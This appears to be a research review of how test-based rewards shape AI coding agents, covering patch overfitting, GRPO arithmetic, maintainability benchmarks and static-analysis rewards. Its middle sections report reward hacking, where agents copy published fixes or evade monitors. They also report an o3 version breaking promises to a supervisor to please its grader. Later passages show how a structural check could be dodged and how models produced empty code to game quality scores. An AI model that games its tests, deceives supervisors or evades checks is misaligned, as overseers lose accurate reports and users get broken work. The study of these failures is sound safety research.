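In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how well passing patches handle inputs that weren't in the tests used to create them. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory university course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that software generated from a model solution. The repair tools GenProg and RSRepair (called TrpAutoRepair in the paper) searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the generated tests on those patches.

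The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the generated tests. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break other behaviour than to fix it. This is worrying for mature projects, whose code normally passes nearly all its tests.

One example shows how a patch can fit its tests too closely. (Here the tool used the generated tests, and the instructor's served as the check.) A student had written a function to find the median of three numbers, and it failed one of the six generated tests, in which the numbers were 2, 0 and 1. One of GenProg's patches contained these lines:

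```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The patched function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. That is correct for 2, 0 and 1, the only one of the six tests where the second number is smaller than the first, so the patch passes all six. But for 6, 2 and 8, it returns 8 instead of 6. The patched function fails two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's faulty version failed only one.

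The tools' patches did worse on the generated tests when the tools could use only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests. The students' final versions failed about as many of the generated tests as the tools' patches did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, and working towards that score may have caused some of their failures, though beginners also make plenty of ordinary mistakes.

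### Were the repaired programs harder to maintain?

In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) tested whether programmers could understand code patched by GenProg. They recruited 157 students and online workers and kept the 102 who answered accurately enough. The study covered 32 real defects and 40 patches. Participants read 50-line extracts and answered questions such as what value a variable would have on a given line.

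Fry and colleagues report that the machine-made patches were slightly harder to maintain than the human ones, but easier when software added comments describing what each machine-made patch did. Compared with the original faulty code, people took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer with the human patches and 10.6% less time with the commented machine patches. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

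The comparison has a serious flaw as evidence for optimising against tests, because Fry and colleagues assumed that the patches worked since they had passed the available tests. Qi and colleagues point out that most GenProg patches were wrong and just removed functionality, which may be why people found the code easy to follow. One patch in the study changed the PHP function that trims unwanted characters from the end of a text. As Fry and colleagues describe it, the new code always removes one character, however many need trimming. A reader could easily work out what that code does without noticing that it is wrong.

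The human patches came with the programmers' own notes from the project's history instead of the generated descriptions, so the study also partly compares two kinds of documentation. It offers little evidence on whether selecting patches by tests makes working code easier or harder to maintain.

### The same problem with language models

In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed and Shinnar (2025) repeated the basic experiment with language models on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One system wrote a patch for each issue, and another wrote a test from the issue's description. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the patches that passed this visible test.

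| Model | Passed the visible test | Of these, failed the hidden tests | After revising against the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 21.8% | 25.5% of 251 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 33.0% | 35.9% of 198 |

The last column shows what happened when the model could revise its work. If a patch failed the visible test, the model saw the test and the error messages and tried again, up to 15 times. It could also change the test, but usually changed the code. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed the visible test, but about two thirds of them failed the hidden tests. In one case, the issue was inconsistent quotation marks, and the model chained together three text replacements that fitted the test's example. Hiding the visible test did little to help, because the model could still keep revising a patch until it learned that the patch had passed.

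These failure rates probably overstate the number of bad patches, since hidden tests in SWE-bench sometimes reject valid fixes. The visible tests may also have been wrong, because a language model wrote them. The outcome was better than in 2015. Ahmed and Shinnar conclude that using visible tests improved results on the hidden ones overall, though by less than scores on the visible tests suggested.

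In all these experiments, the tests selected or shaped individual patches. Reinforcement learning also changes the model, so whatever helped it pass the tests on one task affects how it writes code on the next. This can affect the properties that tests miss in three ways. They may fail to improve because training neither rewards nor penalises them. They may change because they happen to correlate with passing. Or the agent may learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

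### The arithmetic of a test reward

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the all-or-nothing test reward as the standard recipe for training software engineering agents. A common training method, GRPO, scores each attempt at a task against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Positive scores reinforce an attempt and negative scores discourage it. Suppose four attempts out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each pass scores (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each failure scores (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Other results work out as follows:

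| Passes out of 8 | Score for each pass | Score for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(When every attempt gets the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, and the training program sets the scores to zero.)

The score doesn't depend on what the code looks like, so the short fix for Django's usernames and the thirty-line one would both score +1. A failing attempt with clear names, good structure and one small mistake scores −1, the same as nonsense.

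If all eight attempts pass, the model learns nothing from the task. Yet a maintainer's other preferences would matter most for these attempts, because they all seem to work and differ mainly in how they are written. All eight will pass more often as the agent gets better at passing the tests.

Wrong tests distort the scores too. If all eight attempts at the Django date task stop the crash but only one returns exactly "0-0-0", that attempt scores +2.65 and the other seven each score −0.38.

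Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed can reward an agent more for doing nothing than for fixing the fault. Take a typical SWE-bench task, with one test for the fault and 51 for existing behaviour. A patch that changes nothing passes 51 of 52 tests, or 98%, while a patch that fixes the fault but breaks two old tests passes 50, or 96%. When Xu and colleagues trained an agent with this kind of reward, its performance collapsed.

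The CodeLift method gives more weight to tests that fewer attempts pass, and treats tests that always pass and fail together as one. An agent trained with it solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.6% for one trained on an all-or-nothing reward. But CodeLift gives no weight to a test that every attempt passes. Eight attempts that pass all the tests still get equal scores, however different their code is.

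### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Neglect would leave an agent's style roughly where it started. Drift can change it a good deal, even though no part of the reward refers to style. Consider an invented example. An agent writes wordy, defensive code (full of checks for unlikely errors) in half of its attempts and lean code in the other half. The wordy code passes 60% of the time, perhaps because one of the extra checks sometimes catches a case that the tests cover. The lean code passes 50% of the time. After each round, training changes how common each style is in proportion to its pass rate:

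new share of wordy code = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 54.5%

Each round multiplies the ratio of wordy to lean code by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1.

| Round | Wordy code | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 86% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 97% | 59.7% |

By round ten, the agent passes the tests only 3.6 percentage points more often, but it has almost stopped writing lean code. A developer who watched only the pass rate would miss this change in style.

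Like the group of eight attempts, this is an illustration and doesn't describe any real agent. A round here does not correspond to a fixed number of training steps, and real training doesn't adjust behaviour exactly in proportion to pass rates. The effect would also be absent or reversed in several situations:

- Both styles pass equally often. In this simple model their shares then stay the same.
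- Lean code passes more often, for example because longer code has more room for mistakes. If the two pass rates were swapped, wordy code would fall to 14% after ten rounds.
- The agent never writes one of the styles, so there is nothing to make more or less common.
- The agent gets better at lean code during training. Once lean code passes as often as wordy code, the drift stops.
- The connection exists only between tasks. If the agent writes wordy code on easy tasks and lean code on hard ones, wordy code passes more often overall. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so this gives wordy code no advantage.

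Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule. Let s be the amount of some trait in an attempt, such as 1 for wordy code and 0 for lean code. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that attempt's probability. Then

change in the average amount of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the first round of the example, ω is 0.6 ÷ 0.55 = 1.09 for wordy code and 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91 for lean code. The covariance comes to 0.045, which is the rise from 50% to 54.5%.

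Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. Training had reinforced agreement with the user because agreeing often enough meant being correct. The model was tiny by current standards and wrote no code, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show which coding habits it affects.

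A trait may spread even if it has no connection with passing tests. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), a model can succeed in two equally rewarded ways, and the one that starts out more common gradually takes over because it occurs more often and so gets reinforced more often. For example, if a model starts with wordy successes in 30% of attempts, lean successes in 20% and failures in 50%, one training step of size 1 in Geodesic's equations raises the ratio of wordy to lean successes from 1.5 to 1.58. If the two start out equally common, chance in the early attempts can decide which one takes over. Geodesic warns that such toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way.

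Some related evidence comes from real models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that even random rewards improved reasoning in the Qwen family of models, but not in others. The paper suggests that training on a narrow set of questions can strengthen answers a model already favours, even when the reward carries no information. However, training need not always favour one style, as *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies it first saw in its pretraining data.

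If the same happens with code, an agent's style after training on tests depends heavily on its style beforehand. Developers who want lean code would then have reason to teach it before reinforcement learning, but that would not preserve the lean style if wordy code passed the tests more often.

### Reward hacking

A patch can pass by accident because the tests are incomplete. In reward hacking, the agent earns the reward without doing the work, for example by obtaining the published fix instead of working one out. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive, a patch that passes the tests though the agent didn't do the task as intended.

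The Qwen Team trained two versions of an agent, one with monitoring for such behaviour and one without, then evaluated both on three variants of SWE-bench. The figures are averages across the three variants.

| Result | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by hacking | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without detected hacking | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

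The last row, the sum of the other two, shows why test scores can mislead. The unmonitored agent passed more often, so a team that looked only at test results would have chosen it, even though the monitored agent solved 1.5 times as many tasks without hacking. During training without monitoring, the pass rate could stay high while the rate of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end.

The clean figures depend on how well the monitor works. *The Verification Horizon* used monitoring both to discourage hacking and to measure it, so an agent that learned to hack undetected would count as clean. The Qwen Team updated the monitor during training to catch new shortcuts, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

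Hacking is also a separate problem from poor code quality. An agent that copies the project's own fix submits code the maintainers have already accepted. The patch may be excellent, but the agent has learned to look for existing answers, which will not help when nobody has written one. Solutions that involve no hacking could also all be wordy and badly organised without setting off the monitor.

Geodesic's toy model suggests why hacking might appear late in training. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while hacking always works. If hacking is rare at the start, the agent first learns to solve tasks honestly, because those attempts are common and often rewarded. Once it succeeds at most of what it can do honestly, the remaining way to get more reward is to hack, and with enough training it switches to hacking.

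### Learning to please the grader

Besides particular shortcuts, an agent may learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3. It is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its users behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

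Højmark and colleagues therefore created cases where the grader and the users preferred different things. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred defensive code while users preferred code that stops at the first error. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy adopted the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'. They repeated this with other style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and with OpenAI's leadership or European law in place of the users.

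Researchers tested four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more on average, but their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations but smaller and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

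A further experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Learning to cheat on tests seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to hack its tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the hacking version. With another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. *Physics of RL*, which presents a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training also makes this kind of reward-seeking more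 likely to emerge.

A model that aims to score well with a grader made only of tests has no reason to keep its code lean. If developers add a measure of quality to the reward, the model will probably write code that scores well on that measure, which may not be the code a maintainer wants. The experiments on style involved false beliefs and trivial choices, so they don't show how far a model would go to satisfy a real measure of quality.

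### Three criteria for a reward

The Qwen Team proposes judging any reward by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A reward is scalable if it takes few enough resources to apply to every attempt in a training run, and faithful if it reflects what the user really wants. It is robust if it stays faithful across varied inputs and when an increasingly capable agent is trying to score well on it.

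| Source of the reward | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only to a thin layer of what users want | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent can exploit them |
| Expert reviewers | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are the Qwen Team's judgements, and some are debatable. Rating tests "relatively robust" seems generous, since the team's own unmonitored agent passed by hacking on more than a quarter of tasks. Tests are resistant to persuasion, but their robustness also depends on whether the agent can interfere with them or find the answer elsewhere.

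Experts may deserve a lower rating too. In METR's blind study, maintainers approved only 68% of the patches their own projects had merged, so a single verdict is unreliable even when nobody is trying to influence it. Experts' robustness is also hard to test at the scale of a training run. An agent that received thousands of rewards from the same reviewers could learn what impresses them, including things that only make code look better.

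The Qwen Team, which also experimented with model judges and users' reactions, concludes that no fixed reward will work indefinitely as agents improve. Its argument is strongest when the agent can still gain by exploiting the difference between the reward and what users want.

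## Testing the structure of code and the ease of later changes

More behavioural tests won't reveal evolvability defects, but an automatic grader can check for them in other ways. It can search the code for a particular structural mistake, or have an agent make another change to the patched program and record whether that change succeeds.

### Checking for particular mistakes

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine functional tests with checks of structure. Their benchmark has 21 tasks, which they call probes, each set in a small C++ project. They built each one around a single design mistake:

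1. Choose a change that a programmer could make in two ways, either by following the project's design or by taking a shortcut that works just as well for now.
2. Write the starting code so that the better route already exists in it.
3. Describe the task as an ordinary request, with no hint about the design.
4. Write hidden functional tests and a hidden check for the shortcut. A patch has to pass both.
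5. Try the check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and adjust it until it reliably separates them.

In one probe, the project already has code that filters records and validates each filter. The agent must add support for filters typed as text, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good patch converts the text into the project's existing filter format and passes it to the validation code. The shortcut is a second parser with its own number checks and error messages. The hidden check searches for signs of this, such as the C++ functions `std::stoi` and `std::isdigit` (which convert text to numbers and recognise digits) or repeated field names and error messages. None of the 23 AI systems passed this probe.

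Another probe asks for a function, `add`, that works on four types of number, which the agent adds over three steps. Of the 23 systems, 17 wrote a separate copy for each type:

```cpp
// Passes the functional tests but fails the structural check
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
// ... and two more copies

// Passes both
template <typename T>
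T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

A programmer who later needs a fifth type has to write a fifth copy in the first version but can use the second version unchanged.

Running 23 systems on 21 probes gave 483 results:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed everything | 36.2% |
| Passed the functional tests but failed the structural check | 13.3% |
| Failed only the functional tests | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
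| Did not compile | 8.7% |

A reward for passing the tests would have gone to 239 patches, the 175 in the first row and the 64 in the second. The structural checks rejected those 64, or 27% of the 239.

Zhu and colleagues designed the probes to provoke such mistakes, so that figure doesn't show how common the mistakes are in ordinary work. Three probes account for 48 of the 64 cases. Some of the checks are also debatable. A maintainer who wanted to support exactly four types might be happy with four one-line functions. In a third probe, the agent has to give a sorting step a narrower view of some data, and the check searches for names that fit the project's conventions, such as `SortView`. Zhu and colleagues say this tests the design and not the naming, but a good design with an unexpected name could still fail, as happens with OpenAI's narrow tests.

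The systems passed 53.5% of the probes that involved a single change, but only 20.6% of those that involved several. A longer task offers more chances to make an ordinary functional mistake, so poor structure may explain only part of the drop.

### Scoring an agent over many changes

A structural check can catch only the mistakes its author thought of. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well an agent copes as a project keeps changing. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project, and the target is a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent, the architect, reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The tests then run, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times, each time starting from the code the programmer left.

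After each round, the code *c* gets a progress score:

a(c) = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ (tests passed by the target version − tests passed at the start)

If the old version passes 50 tests and the target version passes 100, code that passes 80 tests scores (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.6. If the code passes fewer tests than the old version, the formula divides the difference by the old version's count instead, so code that passes 40 tests scores (40 − 50) ÷ 50 = −0.2.

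EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ·a(cᵢ) ÷ Σ γⁱ

Here cᵢ is the code after round i, and γ is a number that is at least 1. When γ is 1, all rounds count equally. A higher γ gives later rounds more weight, because the harm from a poor early design should appear later. Take two agents with these scores over three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
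|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

With γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so agent A gets (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3) ÷ 14 = 0.47.

EvoScore still measures whether code passes tests. Agent A's score can fall only if its code stops passing tests it passed before. Bad structure may be the cause, but so may carelessness or a badly written requirement. As γ grows, EvoScore also approaches the final round's score, which is an ordinary test score for one long task. There is no run on human code for comparison, so the score can't distinguish an agent that writes code that is hard to extend from one that is bad at extending code.

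It does show that agents often break working code. Most of the 20 models Chen and colleagues tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed this on more than half.

### Is agents' code harder to build on?

To test how easily code can be changed later, researchers can give an agent the same task twice, once on top of human code and once on top of an agent's. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They took 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, and deleted the bodies of the relevant functions but kept their names and arguments. An agent then rewrote the bodies. The researchers kept its version if it passed the existing tests and hadn't already resolved the benchmark's issue by accident.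 The same model then tried to resolve that issue, starting either from the agent's version or from the original human code.

In tests of four models on four benchmarks, the success rate was lower on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and higher in three. Across all runs, the models resolved about 53% of the issues on human code and 48% on agent code.

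Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases in which the model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. If the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human one, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code silently substitutes a default. The existing tests didn't cover the difference, but tests for the next task might. Four standard measures of complexity and length, applied to the agent's first piece of code, didn't help predict which version would do better.

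A model judge examined 262 failures on agent code that differed from the human version and attributed only 21% of them to the difference, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Silently substituting a default changes what the program does, so if the substitution causes harm, it is a functional defect that the tests missed.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three successive tasks from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier patches and once on code containing its own. Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results.

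Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by 1.8 points in the other direction by chance. The 5.6-point gap widened to 14 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. The next table uses this stricter standard and groups the results by the state of the agent's code before the new task.

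| Agent's code before the new task | Pairs | Success on the developers' code | Success on the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

So the whole disadvantage comes from code that was already broken. The 1.9% is so low partly because nobody told the agents about the earlier failures, and they couldn't see the tests. But the agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task itself. In one case, an agent wrote a function that split a text into lines and lost the line breaks. On the next task it found the faulty code, copied the method and failed again.

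Some of the code counted as broken may have been acceptable. In 26% of the inherited failures, a name was missing or a function took the wrong arguments, so the tests may have required the interface the developers had chosen. When Pan and colleagues counted only cases where the code ran but gave wrong results, the agents' completion rate on new tasks was still 4.4 percentage points lower.

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain may disagree less than they seem to. In CodeThread, success fell by about 5 points even though the agent code had also passed the existing tests. In SWE-Maintain's second group, success on the new task alone was 1.4 points lower on agent code, with a confidence interval from a drop of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.1. CodeThread's tests may also have missed more of the faults. Either way, the best-supported explanation is that agents fail because the code they are changing already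 behaves wrongly or differently. Neither study found that the usual signs of poor structure predict when a later change will fail.

This doesn't show that structure is harmless, because structure had little chance to affect the results in either study. CodeThread kept the function names and arguments, so people had already decided how to divide up the code. The typical project in SWE-Maintain has only 1,744 lines, and each sequence has three tasks.

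One of SWE-Maintain's cases shows how poor structure could cause trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work with Python 3, which had removed the function `xrange`. The developers had fixed the problem once for the whole file by defining a replacement. The agent changed only the parts its task used, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code in the project relied on the developers' replacement, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task in the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since the project's later code was written around the developers' solution.

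Agents' code gets messier over longer sequences of changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs from scratch and extend them over three to eight stages. Complexity became more concentrated in already complex functions in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5%. Instructions to write good code made the first version cleaner but didn't slow the decline. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, although larger programs would cost more to extend even if they were well organised.

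Newer models still break working features, though less often than these results might suggest. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on features that a simulated user kept extending. When requirements that had already worked were checked again, they failed 11.4% of the time. After a failed stage, the agents received up to two reports of what was wrong, but they got everything working in only 15.4% of cases.

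### Does maintainability still matter if agents do the maintaining?

Evolvability defects slow down the next programmer, but they may barely slow down an agent. An agent can read a 2,000-line function in seconds and doesn't get bored updating six copies of the same code. If the code becomes unmanageable, agents can rewrite it, as they did with Bun. Next year's models will probably cope with bad code better than this year's. On this view, a reward for clean code would make agents work to help human programmers who no longer read the code.

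The best direct evidence for much of this comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), which compared clean and messy versions of six projects. Both versions of each project behaved the same way. Agents produced each pair either by making a clean project messy, for example by duplicating code and merging functions, or by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code.

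The agent worked more efficiently on the clean code, using 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) and returning 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so the company benefits from the finding that clean code saves tokens, but not from the finding that the pass rate stayed the same. The savings also varied by task. The agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on the clean version when a task involved several modules, but slightly more when the task was in a single complicated function, probably because the cleanup had spread the logic over more places.

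Some evidence suggests that cleaner code also helps AI tools succeed. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) describes CodeHealth, the company CodeScene's score for how hard a file is for people to understand. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) reports that AI tools perform better on code with a healthy score, although its research is about writing tests, not maintaining a project.

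In the older experiments, bad structure slowed people down by about a third. Those experiments used different systems, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but bad structure seems to hurt people more than agents. So the objection seems largely right about short tasks that only agents will work on. It is weaker for long projects, where every change takes a little extra work and nobody has measured the total.

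It also assumes that people will stop reading the code. At present, someone usually has to understand and approve an agent's patch. If a person has to answer for a change, as Ladybird's founder wants, they can't leave all of that understanding to the agent. Code that is hard to follow would also slow down review, which already takes longer at firms that have adopted agents. For example, a reviewer has to confirm that all six copies of a security check are correct, even though an agent can cope with the duplication.

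None of these new experiments measured how much work it takes to change the code later. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agents' code but left it out because they would have needed to recruit too many developers.

### Using these methods in training

Structural checks would make a convenient reward in some ways. They take almost no time to run, their results arrive with the test results, and it's clear which patch produced each result. But writing them takes a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues wrote and validated 21 probes by hand, while a training run may need thousands of tasks.

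Agents could also learn to get around the structural checks. The published excerpt of Zhu and colleagues' filter check searches for `std::stoi`, `std::isdigit` and a function called `ParseInlineFilter`. A patch could contain a complete second parser and still avoid all three by converting numbers with `std::from_chars` and giving the function another name. If the check were part of the reward, an agent could learn this without seeing it, because attempts that happened to use `std::from_chars` would score higher. Zhu and colleagues built the checks to diagnose agents that hadn't trained on them, and didn't propose them as a reward.

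Tests based on later changes are harder to exploit, because the agent doesn't know which change will come next, but they cost much more. In SlopCodeBench, one stage with GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 and took six minutes on average. At that rate, testing eight attempts at a task with two further changes each would add about $24 and at least 12 minutes. Some training methods avoid the expense of running even ordinary repository tests. SWE-RL, for example, scores patches by their similarity to the reference patch, according to Masud and colleagues.

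Assigning credit is also difficult. If the third change fails, the cause could be the first patch, the second, or bad luck on the third. Giving all eight attempts the same later task removes differences in difficulty, but not luck. Suppose a later change succeeds 50% of the time on one patch and 45% on another, about the gap that Patel and colleagues found. With n runs on each patch, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.71 ÷ √n, so it would take about 800 runs on each patch for the 5-point gap to be twice the standard error. Training doesn't need certainty about every patch, since errors average out over many tasks, but learning from such a weak signal would still take a great many runs.

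Token use is noisy, like success or failure, though it might seem a more sensitive signal. When Trivedi and Schmitt repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. Clean code reduced token use by only about 7%.

Rewarding later success could also encourage habits that reviewers dislike. In an exploratory analysis, Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier patch was more likely to help with the next task if it had changed functions that the task needed. An agent rewarded for helping with the next task might start making unnecessary changes, which are a common reason for rejecting patches. If agents make all the later changes, the reward also favours code that agents can easily work with, which may not be the code that people find easiest to read.

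Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train agents on sequences of tasks and keep running the tests from earlier ones. Each later task would also be a training task, so the main extra work would be running more tests. An agent would lose its reward if it broke something it had built two tasks earlier, which is where SWE-Maintain found the largest losses. But the reward would still depend on tests, so it wouldn't penalise an agent for adding a second parser that works.

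## Adding automatic code measurements to the reward

Most programming languages already have static analysis tools. A training program can apply them to any patch, so nobody has to write a new check for each task as Zhu and colleagues did. The best known are linters, which search code for patterns that usually indicate a mistake or a style violation. Other tools count branches, look for copied text or measure the size of a change.

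Each measurement stands in for a complaint that reviewers make, and an agent can improve each one without improving the code:

| Measurement | Complaint it approximates | How to improve the number but not the code |
|---|---|---|
| Linter warnings | Poor style, some bad names, missing documentation | Add a comment that switches the warning off, or a description that only repeats the function's name |
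| Complexity, often the number of branching points in a function plus one | Code that is needlessly complicated or hard to follow | Cut the function into fragments that make sense only when read together |
| Duplication, usually repeated stretches of text | Copied code | Rename variables or reorder lines until the copies no longer match |
| Lines changed | Oversized patches, unnecessary changes | Leave out documentation and tests, or squeeze several steps into one line |
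| Files touched | Changes unrelated to the task | Put a new function in a file the patch already changes, even if it belongs in another module |

The measurements also don't reflect what the code is for. In the stdlib task, the agent's function contained a special case that never applies. That branch adds one to the function's complexity, so a reward for low complexity would favour deleting it. But each of the agent's argument checks also adds one, so the reward would favour deleting those too, even though a maintainer might want to keep them.

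A fixed limit on lines changed would be a bad rule because reviewers accept large patches when the task requires them. GRPO partly avoids this problem by comparing attempts at the same task. The thirty-line username fix would score lower than Django's two-line fix, while an attempt at a feature that needs 400 lines would be compared only with other attempts at that feature.

The reward should count only the problems that a patch adds, so that the agent isn't penalized for problems in old code. But a patch that changes nothing gets a perfect score on all five measurements, because it adds no warnings, complexity or duplication and touches no lines or files.

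### Rewards for quality alone

Models do produce this kind of solution in practice. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Of these, 124 trained the model, mostly to improve speed or security. Kadam concludes that rewards based only on quality lead models to write empty, trivial or very short code, and that the reinforcement learning methods in the review that avoid this also reward correctness. One study in the review found that effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a widely used formula based on length and complexity. Model judges may err in the other direction, because they tend to favour length.

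Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such collapse in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only for code in which their analyser found no defects, and the model learned to produce empty programs or only comments.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, had the same problem with security. They used CodeGuru, Amazon's code analyser, to decide whether a model's answer was secure, and the model learned that an answer without code always counted as secure. They changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. Refusals still earned most of the reward because the model needs to refuse malicious requests.

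The 0.8 reward still gives the model some reason to refuse. If its code for a request would be secure 70% of the time, writing it earns 0.7 on average, while refusing earns 0.8. But the training also included ordinary programming problems, where a refusal fails the tests, and basic security questions, where a model judge penalised refusals. On a separate set of harmless coding requests, the model answered 97.3% with secure code, up from 83.9%.

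Requiring the answer to contain code isn't enough either. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes training a model to build web pages using a reward based only on a compiler and a linter. The model learned to write a header and a few labelled boxes, followed by broken or repeated text. About 74% of its programs compiled, but in such cases the user saw a blank page, and the quality scores from a model judge stagnated. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the reward combined a security score with partial credit for valid syntax, running and producing output. The security checker Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the trained model's programs, but only 5% of them passed even one test.

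One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which write a rough version of the whole program and then refine it. These models failed the tests so often that they learned little from a test reward, so the researchers instead used the score from Pylint, a Python linter that reports undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. After this training, one model, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 53.9% after training with the test reward.

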